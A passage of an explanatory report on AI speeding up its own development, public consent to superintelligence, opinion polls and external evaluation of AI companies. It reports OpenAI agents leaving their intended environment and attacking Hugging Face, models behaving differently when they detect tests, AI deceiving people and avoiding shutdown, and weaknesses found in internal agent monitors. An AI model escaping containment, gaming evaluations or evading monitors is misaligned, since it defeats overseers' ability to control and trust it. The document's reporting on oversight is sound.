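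Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour. Finally, AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power, which faster research does not increase. The table applies these steps to Anthropic's two figures, assuming that better methods previously accounted for half of all progress.

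| | 8 times the code | 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Speed at which methods improve | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Overall speed of AI progress | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

These rough illustrations assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but they show why a company could write 45 times as much code without doubling its rate of progress.

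Similarly, even if Claude instantly did the 26% of work that it led, Anthropic would work only 1.35 times as fast. The company has already hit this kind of bottleneck, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up its own development. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, staff and computing power. As the previous section described, they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would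 be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. One possible reason is that METR's figures for Anthropic's older models were too low. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot check the 80% figure.

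If the doubling is real, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling, using the calculation in the table. Doubling overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, raised this to roughly ten times because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

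A doubling is also the threshold for some of the promises to delay in Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

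### Why an explosion might not happen

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) argues that good ideas get harder to find. His best example is computer chips. Manufacturers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s they needed around 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up that pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) ranks his paper among the strongest sceptical works.

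Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. A process that depends on several inputs can go only as fast as the scarcest one allows, and computers eventually run into physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have also often produced modest gains in performance. In chess, for instance, steady improvement has required repeatedly multiplying the computing power.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew, and a company can copy an AI researcher far more quickly than a university can train a person. Scarce computing power is a more serious obstacle, because the copies need chips both to think and to run experiments. Under Cotra's assumptions, ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would make research only about 3.2 times as fast. If extra labour can't make up for missing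 experiments at all, research would go no faster.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but possible, citing shortages of chips and electricity and the chance that more training alone might not produce good research judgement. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Thorstad's argument is strongest against growth that keeps accelerating until AI is many times more intelligent than people, and is less reassuring about the next few years. A burst of progress that faded after two years would not be an intelligence explosion in his sense, but it could end before a legislature passed a law. Rendall and colleagues mention another common objection, that new ideas must pass through procurement and production. These steps could delay economic effects without slowing research inside an AI company.

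### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

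Changing the question moved the forecast much further. The researchers gave a 50% date of 2116 for machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, 69 years after their 2047 date for every *task*. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. The researchers evidently had no settled view of when AI would match people, so 2047 is a poor basis for a plan.

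Rendall and colleagues point out that more than half of these researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many therefore took something like an intelligence explosion seriously, even though they placed it decades away.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. They gave a 28% chance that it would still be a useful assistant without transforming much.

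Leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor before 2029. Amodei thinks his "country of geniuses" is likely if current trends continue for just another year or two. These leaders know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen, but their companies also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. The business professor Ethan Mollick described Anthropic's claims as "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

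### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a leading American company automates programming early in 2027, then AI research itself, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. People lose control of the AI in the ending where the company keeps racing against China, and keep control in the ending where it slows down.

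AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025 they had moved their estimates later still, with Kokotajlo giving a date of around 2030. In spring 2026 they moved them earlier again, partly because AI's time horizon was growing faster.

Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, so a delay of a few years doesn't prove that the scenario was alarmist, as critics claimed, though it does show how imprecise such dates are. Cotra now thinks METR's findings point to much earlier dates than the AI 2027 team has projected. If the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. That calculation assumes a strong feedback loop, which a single year of faster progress at one company can't establish.

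### How past forecasts have fared

Early enthusiasts were far too optimistic. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Anyone who had rushed to prepare for this would have wasted a lot of effort.

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI gave it an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *Superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the time horizon was also too low, even though she follows AI closely and had underestimated it before.

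Both of these misses concerned tasks with answers that people or computers can check. They are a reason to expect automated engineering to arrive early, but weaker evidence about when AI will choose research directions well, a skill that Anthropic and OpenAI both still describe as mostly human.

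## Why should the public have a say, and what does it want?

A few companies now decide how much danger to accept from AI in exchange for faster cures or cheaper software, while people who have no part in the decision bear the risk. Experts can argue from evidence about when AI will match human researchers, but forecasts can't determine how much danger is acceptable or who should decide. There are four main arguments for giving the public a say. Each has a different basis, so a person can reject one and still accept the others.

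### Consent to a shared danger

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger says no, but the driver at least asks. Häggström thinks a company releasing an AI system that might escape human control has an even stronger duty of restraint. Nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of people could die, and the company has asked almost none of them.

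In medicine, a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of treatment. This rule doesn't transfer easily to technologies that affect everyone. If each of eight billion people had a veto, one person could stop any large project, including most of those that made societies rich. If a majority could approve the project instead, the minority would bear a risk they had refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call such majority approval informed consent.

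Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. This would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who know enough to judge it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

People often object that no earlier technology needed general consent. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter listed fire, the printing press, cars and mobile phones. This is mostly true, but societies could introduce seat belts after cars had killed people, while loss of control over AI might not leave a chance to add safeguards afterwards. The argument for consent is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot.

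People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would tolerate for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström says his own is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half at the 35th release (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Several companies could each respect a 2% limit and together impose a risk that Aaronson himself would reject, so somebody has to set a limit on their combined risk.

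### Power without a mandate

The argument from consent concerns danger, but people could still object to a company's power even if its AI were perfectly safe. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a part in making decisions that affect them. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place, and warns that AI governance could otherwise be left to an unaccountable elite.

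The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them needs a limit. A new supermarket can ruin the shop next door, but few people think the shopkeeper should have a vote on whether it opens. However, the heads of the AI companies predict that their technology will transform all of society, so they can't easily claim that building it is an ordinary business decision.

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) offers a more exact test for companies whose systems, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots, shape how people deal with one another. He argues that these companies' power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it.

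Good results are not enough to pass Lazar's test. Suppose a company automated most office work and everyone became richer. The end might be justified, but nobody would have authorised the company to reorganise the labour market, and a clerk who lost her job could not challenge the decision.

One reply is that elected governments already represent the public. Legislators can regulate AI, and if they choose not to, that is also a democratic decision. Voters who disagree can elect somebody else. For example, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that US President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

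This reply has some force, and it means that an ordinary law, passed after an open debate, could give the public a say without a new institution. But an election combines dozens of issues, so a vote for a president is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about superintelligence. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would share in a catastrophe without having a vote in the country where most of the leading companies are.

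### Private gains and shared losses

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an *externality*. As the two-firm game showed, a company that considers only its own losses will take too much risk. Lawsuits cannot fully correct this when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

Even Dean Ball, a leading opponent of a ban on superintelligence, agrees that extreme risks, such as somebody using an AI model to start a pandemic, justify public policy beyond lawsuits. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, discussed this example in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate. If the pandemic did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated. (At a valuation of $1.2 trillion, selling the whole company would cover about 1% of the damage.) But Ball would prefer specific measures against biological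 and cyber attacks to a large new regulator.

The same imbalance may exist between countries. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a forum essay, argues that all of humanity shares the risk of superintelligence while the benefits would be concentrated in the United States, China or both. Whichever country built it first would then stop others from following, as the nuclear powers did with non-proliferation treaties. The essay is too pessimistic about some benefits, since a drug discovered in California can treat a patient in Kenya, though the patient may not be able to afford it.

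People outside the AI companies also gain from AI, so they lose something when it is delayed. Many families, like Amodei's, have lost someone to a disease that became curable a few years later. We can use arithmetic to help judge how much this should count.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worth it, counting only people alive today. If AI would save five million lives a year, the delay would have to reduce that chance by more than 0.0625 percentage points, or one in 1,600.

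Delay can be right even if AI would save many lives, but only if the danger is real and somebody uses the extra time to reduce it. Aaronson points out that a world without advanced AI might also be more exposed to pandemics or nuclear war, which strengthens the case against delay. But much of the medical benefit may come from specialised tools, which a rule about superintelligence could leave unrestricted.

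### What AI is for

Engineers know far more than most people about how AI works, but that gives them no special authority on whether a society should want machines that can do all its work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people who discuss AGI make conflicting value choices when they decide what to aim for. For example, a company that measures progress by the share of paid jobs AI can do has a different goal from one that counts the diseases AI helps to cure, and no experiment can show which goal is better.

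The paper concludes that such choices need politically legitimate procedures. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees democracy as a way of solving shared problems in which everyone can take part, people can dissent, and the community revises its decisions in light of experience. This is a reason to prefer reversible steps, which the community can correct if they turn out to be mistakes.

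The public's lack of expertise doesn't give engineers the right to choose on everyone's behalf. Legislators aren't AI experts either, and criminal courts let untrained jurors reach a verdict after hearing experts disagree. But someone who thinks AI only completes sentences will probably see no danger in it, and someone who knows it mainly from films may see danger everywhere. That is a good reason to inform people before asking them what they want, and to be careful with quick opinion polls.

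### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". By July 2026, it had 71,390 signatures.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Bengio and Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the retired US military chief Mike Mullen, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

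Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the new statement concerned only superintelligence, and many signatories wanted other AI development to continue. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several who favoured AI tools for medicine or energy. It also quotes Russell, who said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", so critics had good reason to read it as a ban.

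Ball's main objection was that nobody can tell whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying them in a restricted setting. He argued that under a legal ban, a specially approved group would have to do this work and would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps under a cartel of governments with armies and police. According to the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

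Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that governments already handle dangerous products without a monopoly. A drug company runs trials, measures the benefits and side effects, and submits the results to experts who have no money at stake. The law could likewise require an AI company to show that its system would not escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. It would list unacceptable harms and not need to define superintelligence.

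Ball doubted that this would work for a technology as general as AI. Aviation regulators can check a turbine blade against a technical standard, but an AI system has no comparable list of parts and uses to check. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use a powerful regulator against useful products, for instance by demanding proof that a model would not eliminate any jobs.

Drug trials are also a poor model because a bad drug harms only the people who take it, which is why trials begin with a few volunteers. The harm from a failed test of a superintelligence might spread beyond the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents have already left their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face. This makes Ball's restricted setting less dependable than he assumed and the scientific condition harder to meet, as he said it would be.

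The consensus condition is easier to meet if it doesn't require proof. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz explains that he signed the statement although he thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept the risk if developers reduced it far enough. Scientists could then study weaker systems and approve one step at a time, learning about the final system before anyone built it. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge when a consensus exists, and a few prominent dissenters might be able to block one indefinitely.

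Superintelligence would also be hard to define in law. Ball worried that a legal definition would cover valuable systems, such as an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics. He expected such an AI by about 2030.

"Strong public buy-in" is no more precise. The statement sets no threshold and doesn't specify which country's public counts or how to measure its support. Opinion polls are the most obvious measure.

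### What the polls find

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the statement. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), cover "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, which correspond roughly to AGI and superintelligence. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans about AI for years without campaigning on it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC began three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation. All of these polls surveyed US adults.

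| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 people | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never 30%; only once confirmed safe and controllable 34%; as quickly as possible 5% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 people | Is AI advancing too quickly? | Too quickly 63%; right pace 19%; too slowly 2%; not sure 16% |
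| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 people | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | Too little 65% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 people | Does more AI in daily life make you feel excited or concerned? | More concerned 52%; equally both 37%; more excited 9% |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 people | Is AI in the US developing too quickly? | Too quickly 64%; about right 27%; too slowly 8% |

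Most Americans appear to think AI is moving too fast. The share who think so hardly changed between February and late September 2026, even though insiders' warnings had drawn wide attention by then. General concern about AI has been steady for longer. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who felt more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed within two points of that since, even as AI's capabilities have grown rapidly.

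Gallup found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

The wording of a poll question makes a large difference to the result. In an April 2025 survey by a group of political scientists, 56% of Americans said they worried AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. A month earlier, 37% had told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race.

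People are also more hopeful when a question mentions science. Annenberg found that 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17% positively. But in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed it would make life worse.

Together, the answers suggest that Americans want AI development slowed and more closely controlled rather than stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* drew that conclusion from a September 2026 poll. When the Associated Press and NORC asked about government priorities, around eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

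Poll questions are more informative when people must choose between caution and its downsides, because caution is easy to support when no downside is mentioned. In Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% chose strict regulation because of the risks and 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation. By contrast, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would argue against an off switch, so this result gives little idea of how much delay they would accept.

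### How strong is support for the statement?

The Future of Life Institute's poll is the most directly relevant to the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* explains that the poll's headline figure of 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe. Both groups oppose building it now, but they would disagree if scientists reached a consensus that it was safe.

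Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He reached this number by counting everyone except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible". That 95% includes people with no clear view, and about 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

Respondents also backed conflicting policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Yet regulating AI like ordinary software, a much lighter approach, was among the three most popular options. Many people probably agreed with any proposal that sounded responsible. The poll is good evidence that Americans want more control over AI than they have now, but weak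 evidence that they support any particular law.

The same poll asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. So a large part of the public would leave the decision to experts. People have less confidence in politicians. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either the Democrats or the Republicans to do it better.

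### Does knowing more about AI change people's minds?

Concern about AI could come mainly from people who know little about it. YouGov found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Bryson Gillette tested whether lack of knowledge explains the concern by asking respondents which of 16 things AI can already do.

High scorers were more likely than low scorers to see good reasons both for and against developing powerful AI. Among high scorers, 91% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Similarly, 79% of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

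Knowledge seems to increase concern, though the test itself may explain part of the gap. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to get those questions right.

People who described themselves as knowledgeable had quite different views. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI. They may understand the technology better than the test could measure, or they may be overconfident or have a financial interest in it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show whether a better-informed public would want more caution.

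### Would people vote on it?

Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. But respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, such as health care or immigration, and people who worry about AI can still vote based on food prices. The result therefore cannot show that politicians would lose votes by ignoring AI.

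AI became an election issue in 2026, partly because of the data centres behind it. Ortutay and Sanders noted in October that these had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. Voters who elect a candidate for opposing a data centre may have no opinion on whether anybody should build superintelligence.

American polls are also a poor guide to world opinion. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew studied. The American majority for caution may therefore not be typical, which matters if "strong public buy-in" means the support of humanity.

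### What people decide after hearing the evidence

Researchers use several methods to try to find out what people think once they have had time to learn about an issue. Some surveys brief respondents and show them arguments on both sides before asking their views. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which specialises in this approach, surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Majorities of both parties supported an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that people were wary of government regulation but more wary of leaving AI unconstrained.

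A citizens' jury explores public opinion in more depth by having a small group, chosen to resemble the wider population, question experts and discuss an issue for several days. In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues published the results of two such juries in Britain, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors compared very accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions with less accurate systems that could.

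The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for decisions outside medicine, such as screening job applicants. The researchers concluded that people may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume. This supports the argument about values, because experts who guessed what patients wanted could have chosen the wrong system for them.

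Thirty-six people are too few to represent a nation, and choosing between diagnostic systems is much easier than deciding whether to build superintelligence. A *deliberative poll* would suit the larger question better. It asks a larger random sample the same questions before and after they study the issue, so the organisers can measure how opinions change. Participants could hear Häggström's case for consent, Ball's case against a ban, and how delay would probably harm patients. If most still wanted to wait, their caution would be hard to dismiss as ignorance. Campaigners would have to stop treating the present polls as a mandate if many participants changed their minds.

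## Can outside experts check what the companies do?

The companies that build frontier AI hold most of the evidence about it, which limits what even a well-informed public can judge. The companies know how they trained each model, how it behaved in tests and what worried their staff. Outsiders can study a released model, but not the more capable one that its developer may already be using for research.

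The companies also have a financial stake in the results of their safety assessments. If an assessment finds a model too dangerous to release, the developer may lose months of revenue while its rivals catch up. Even honest employees who own shares can give the benefit of the doubt to the conclusion they prefer.

People can also make the same mistake even if none of them stands to gain from it. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 reviews (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But if they all rely on the same false assumption, they may all miss it, and five approvals are little better evidence than one. AI researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and often move between the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Outside experts help most if they are likely to make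 different mistakes.

### Three earlier reviews

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe did some calculations and concluded that it could not. Compton's figure of three in a million, which Polborn mocked, comes from this episode. The best-known written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

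The three physicists compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at extremely high temperatures. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. The physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

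The Los Alamos physicists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but a calculation cannot account for a reaction that nobody has thought to include. In 1954 the laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Wartime secrecy had limited review of the atmosphere calculation to people working on the bomb, who were the most likely to share a mistaken assumption.

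Biologists reviewed a danger more openly in the 1970s. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to discuss the problem. AI researchers agreed on their own principles at Asilomar in 2017.

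The biologists had almost no data on how likely an accident was, so they matched precautions to the suspected danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

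The meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and many of the people recommending the rules wanted to do the experiments. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied, and in 1976 it halted the riskier experiments at the city's universities and appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions. These laypeople had questioned experts on a technical subject and reached a workable decision.

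Physicists had better evidence when they reviewed particle colliders. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. In 1999, Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Reviewers of CERN's larger collider near Geneva used similar reasoning in 2003 and 2008.

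This reassured people who did not trust the builders' theories, because the evidence came from nature. No superintelligence has ever existed, so there is no equivalent natural evidence for AI.

Even so, the collider reviews could not settle how small a risk was acceptable. Another team of physicists had calculated that the chance of catastrophe at Brookhaven was below one in 50 million, and thought this reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, such a limit still allowed for an average of 120 deaths, which few people would accept for the sake of an experiment.

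*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that when an estimated probability of disaster is tiny, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong. Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the review contains a serious flaw, and the true risk in that case is one in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in ten million, or 100 times the published figure. Making the same calculation more precise doesn't reduce this part of the risk, but another review by people who think differently can.

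### Reports, tests and investigations

Reading what an AI company publishes is the shallowest form of access to it. Companies issue reports on the abilities and dangers of their models, and an outside expert can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in them. In May 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. But a reader cannot tell what a company has left out, and Anthropic could have avoided this criticism by publishing less.

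Evaluators can also test a model shortly before its release. METR did so for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. This lets outsiders make their own observations, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why it is not enough:

- A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst losses of control could happen then.
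- Many risks depend on how the company supervises its models as well as on the models themselves.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Apollo, which specialises in testing whether AI systems work covertly against their developers, says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

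The science of testing is also young. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the methods and the independence of outside evaluators. Testing can prove that a danger exists, but a model may pass only because the evaluators did not look in the right place.

Investigators who examine an incident know that something has gone wrong and can look for the cause, but they come too late to protect the people already harmed. In July, METR published guidance on the questions that outside investigators should answer and the access they might need. METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it, whereas an air accident investigator has a legal right to the flight recorder.

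METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. In separate exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside researchers found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own agents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* get the deepest access. They work inside a company for weeks or months and can see much of what its staff see. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trained its models, check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. This was the first step of a plan to slow the industry down, and the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own.

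On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea great and said his company would do the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the main terms. Six METR researchers have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can demand redactions in a few categories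 agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The right to publish did not guarantee that the public would see the evidence. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report. The assessment had started in August under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and according to METR, the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

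Anthropic's reason is serious, because a report that helped rivals catch up could make the race more dangerous. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent and competent.

OpenAI's programme began later and gives less access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations:

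- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice if they did.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to find and fix problems during training.

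Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any additional access it requests. It accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

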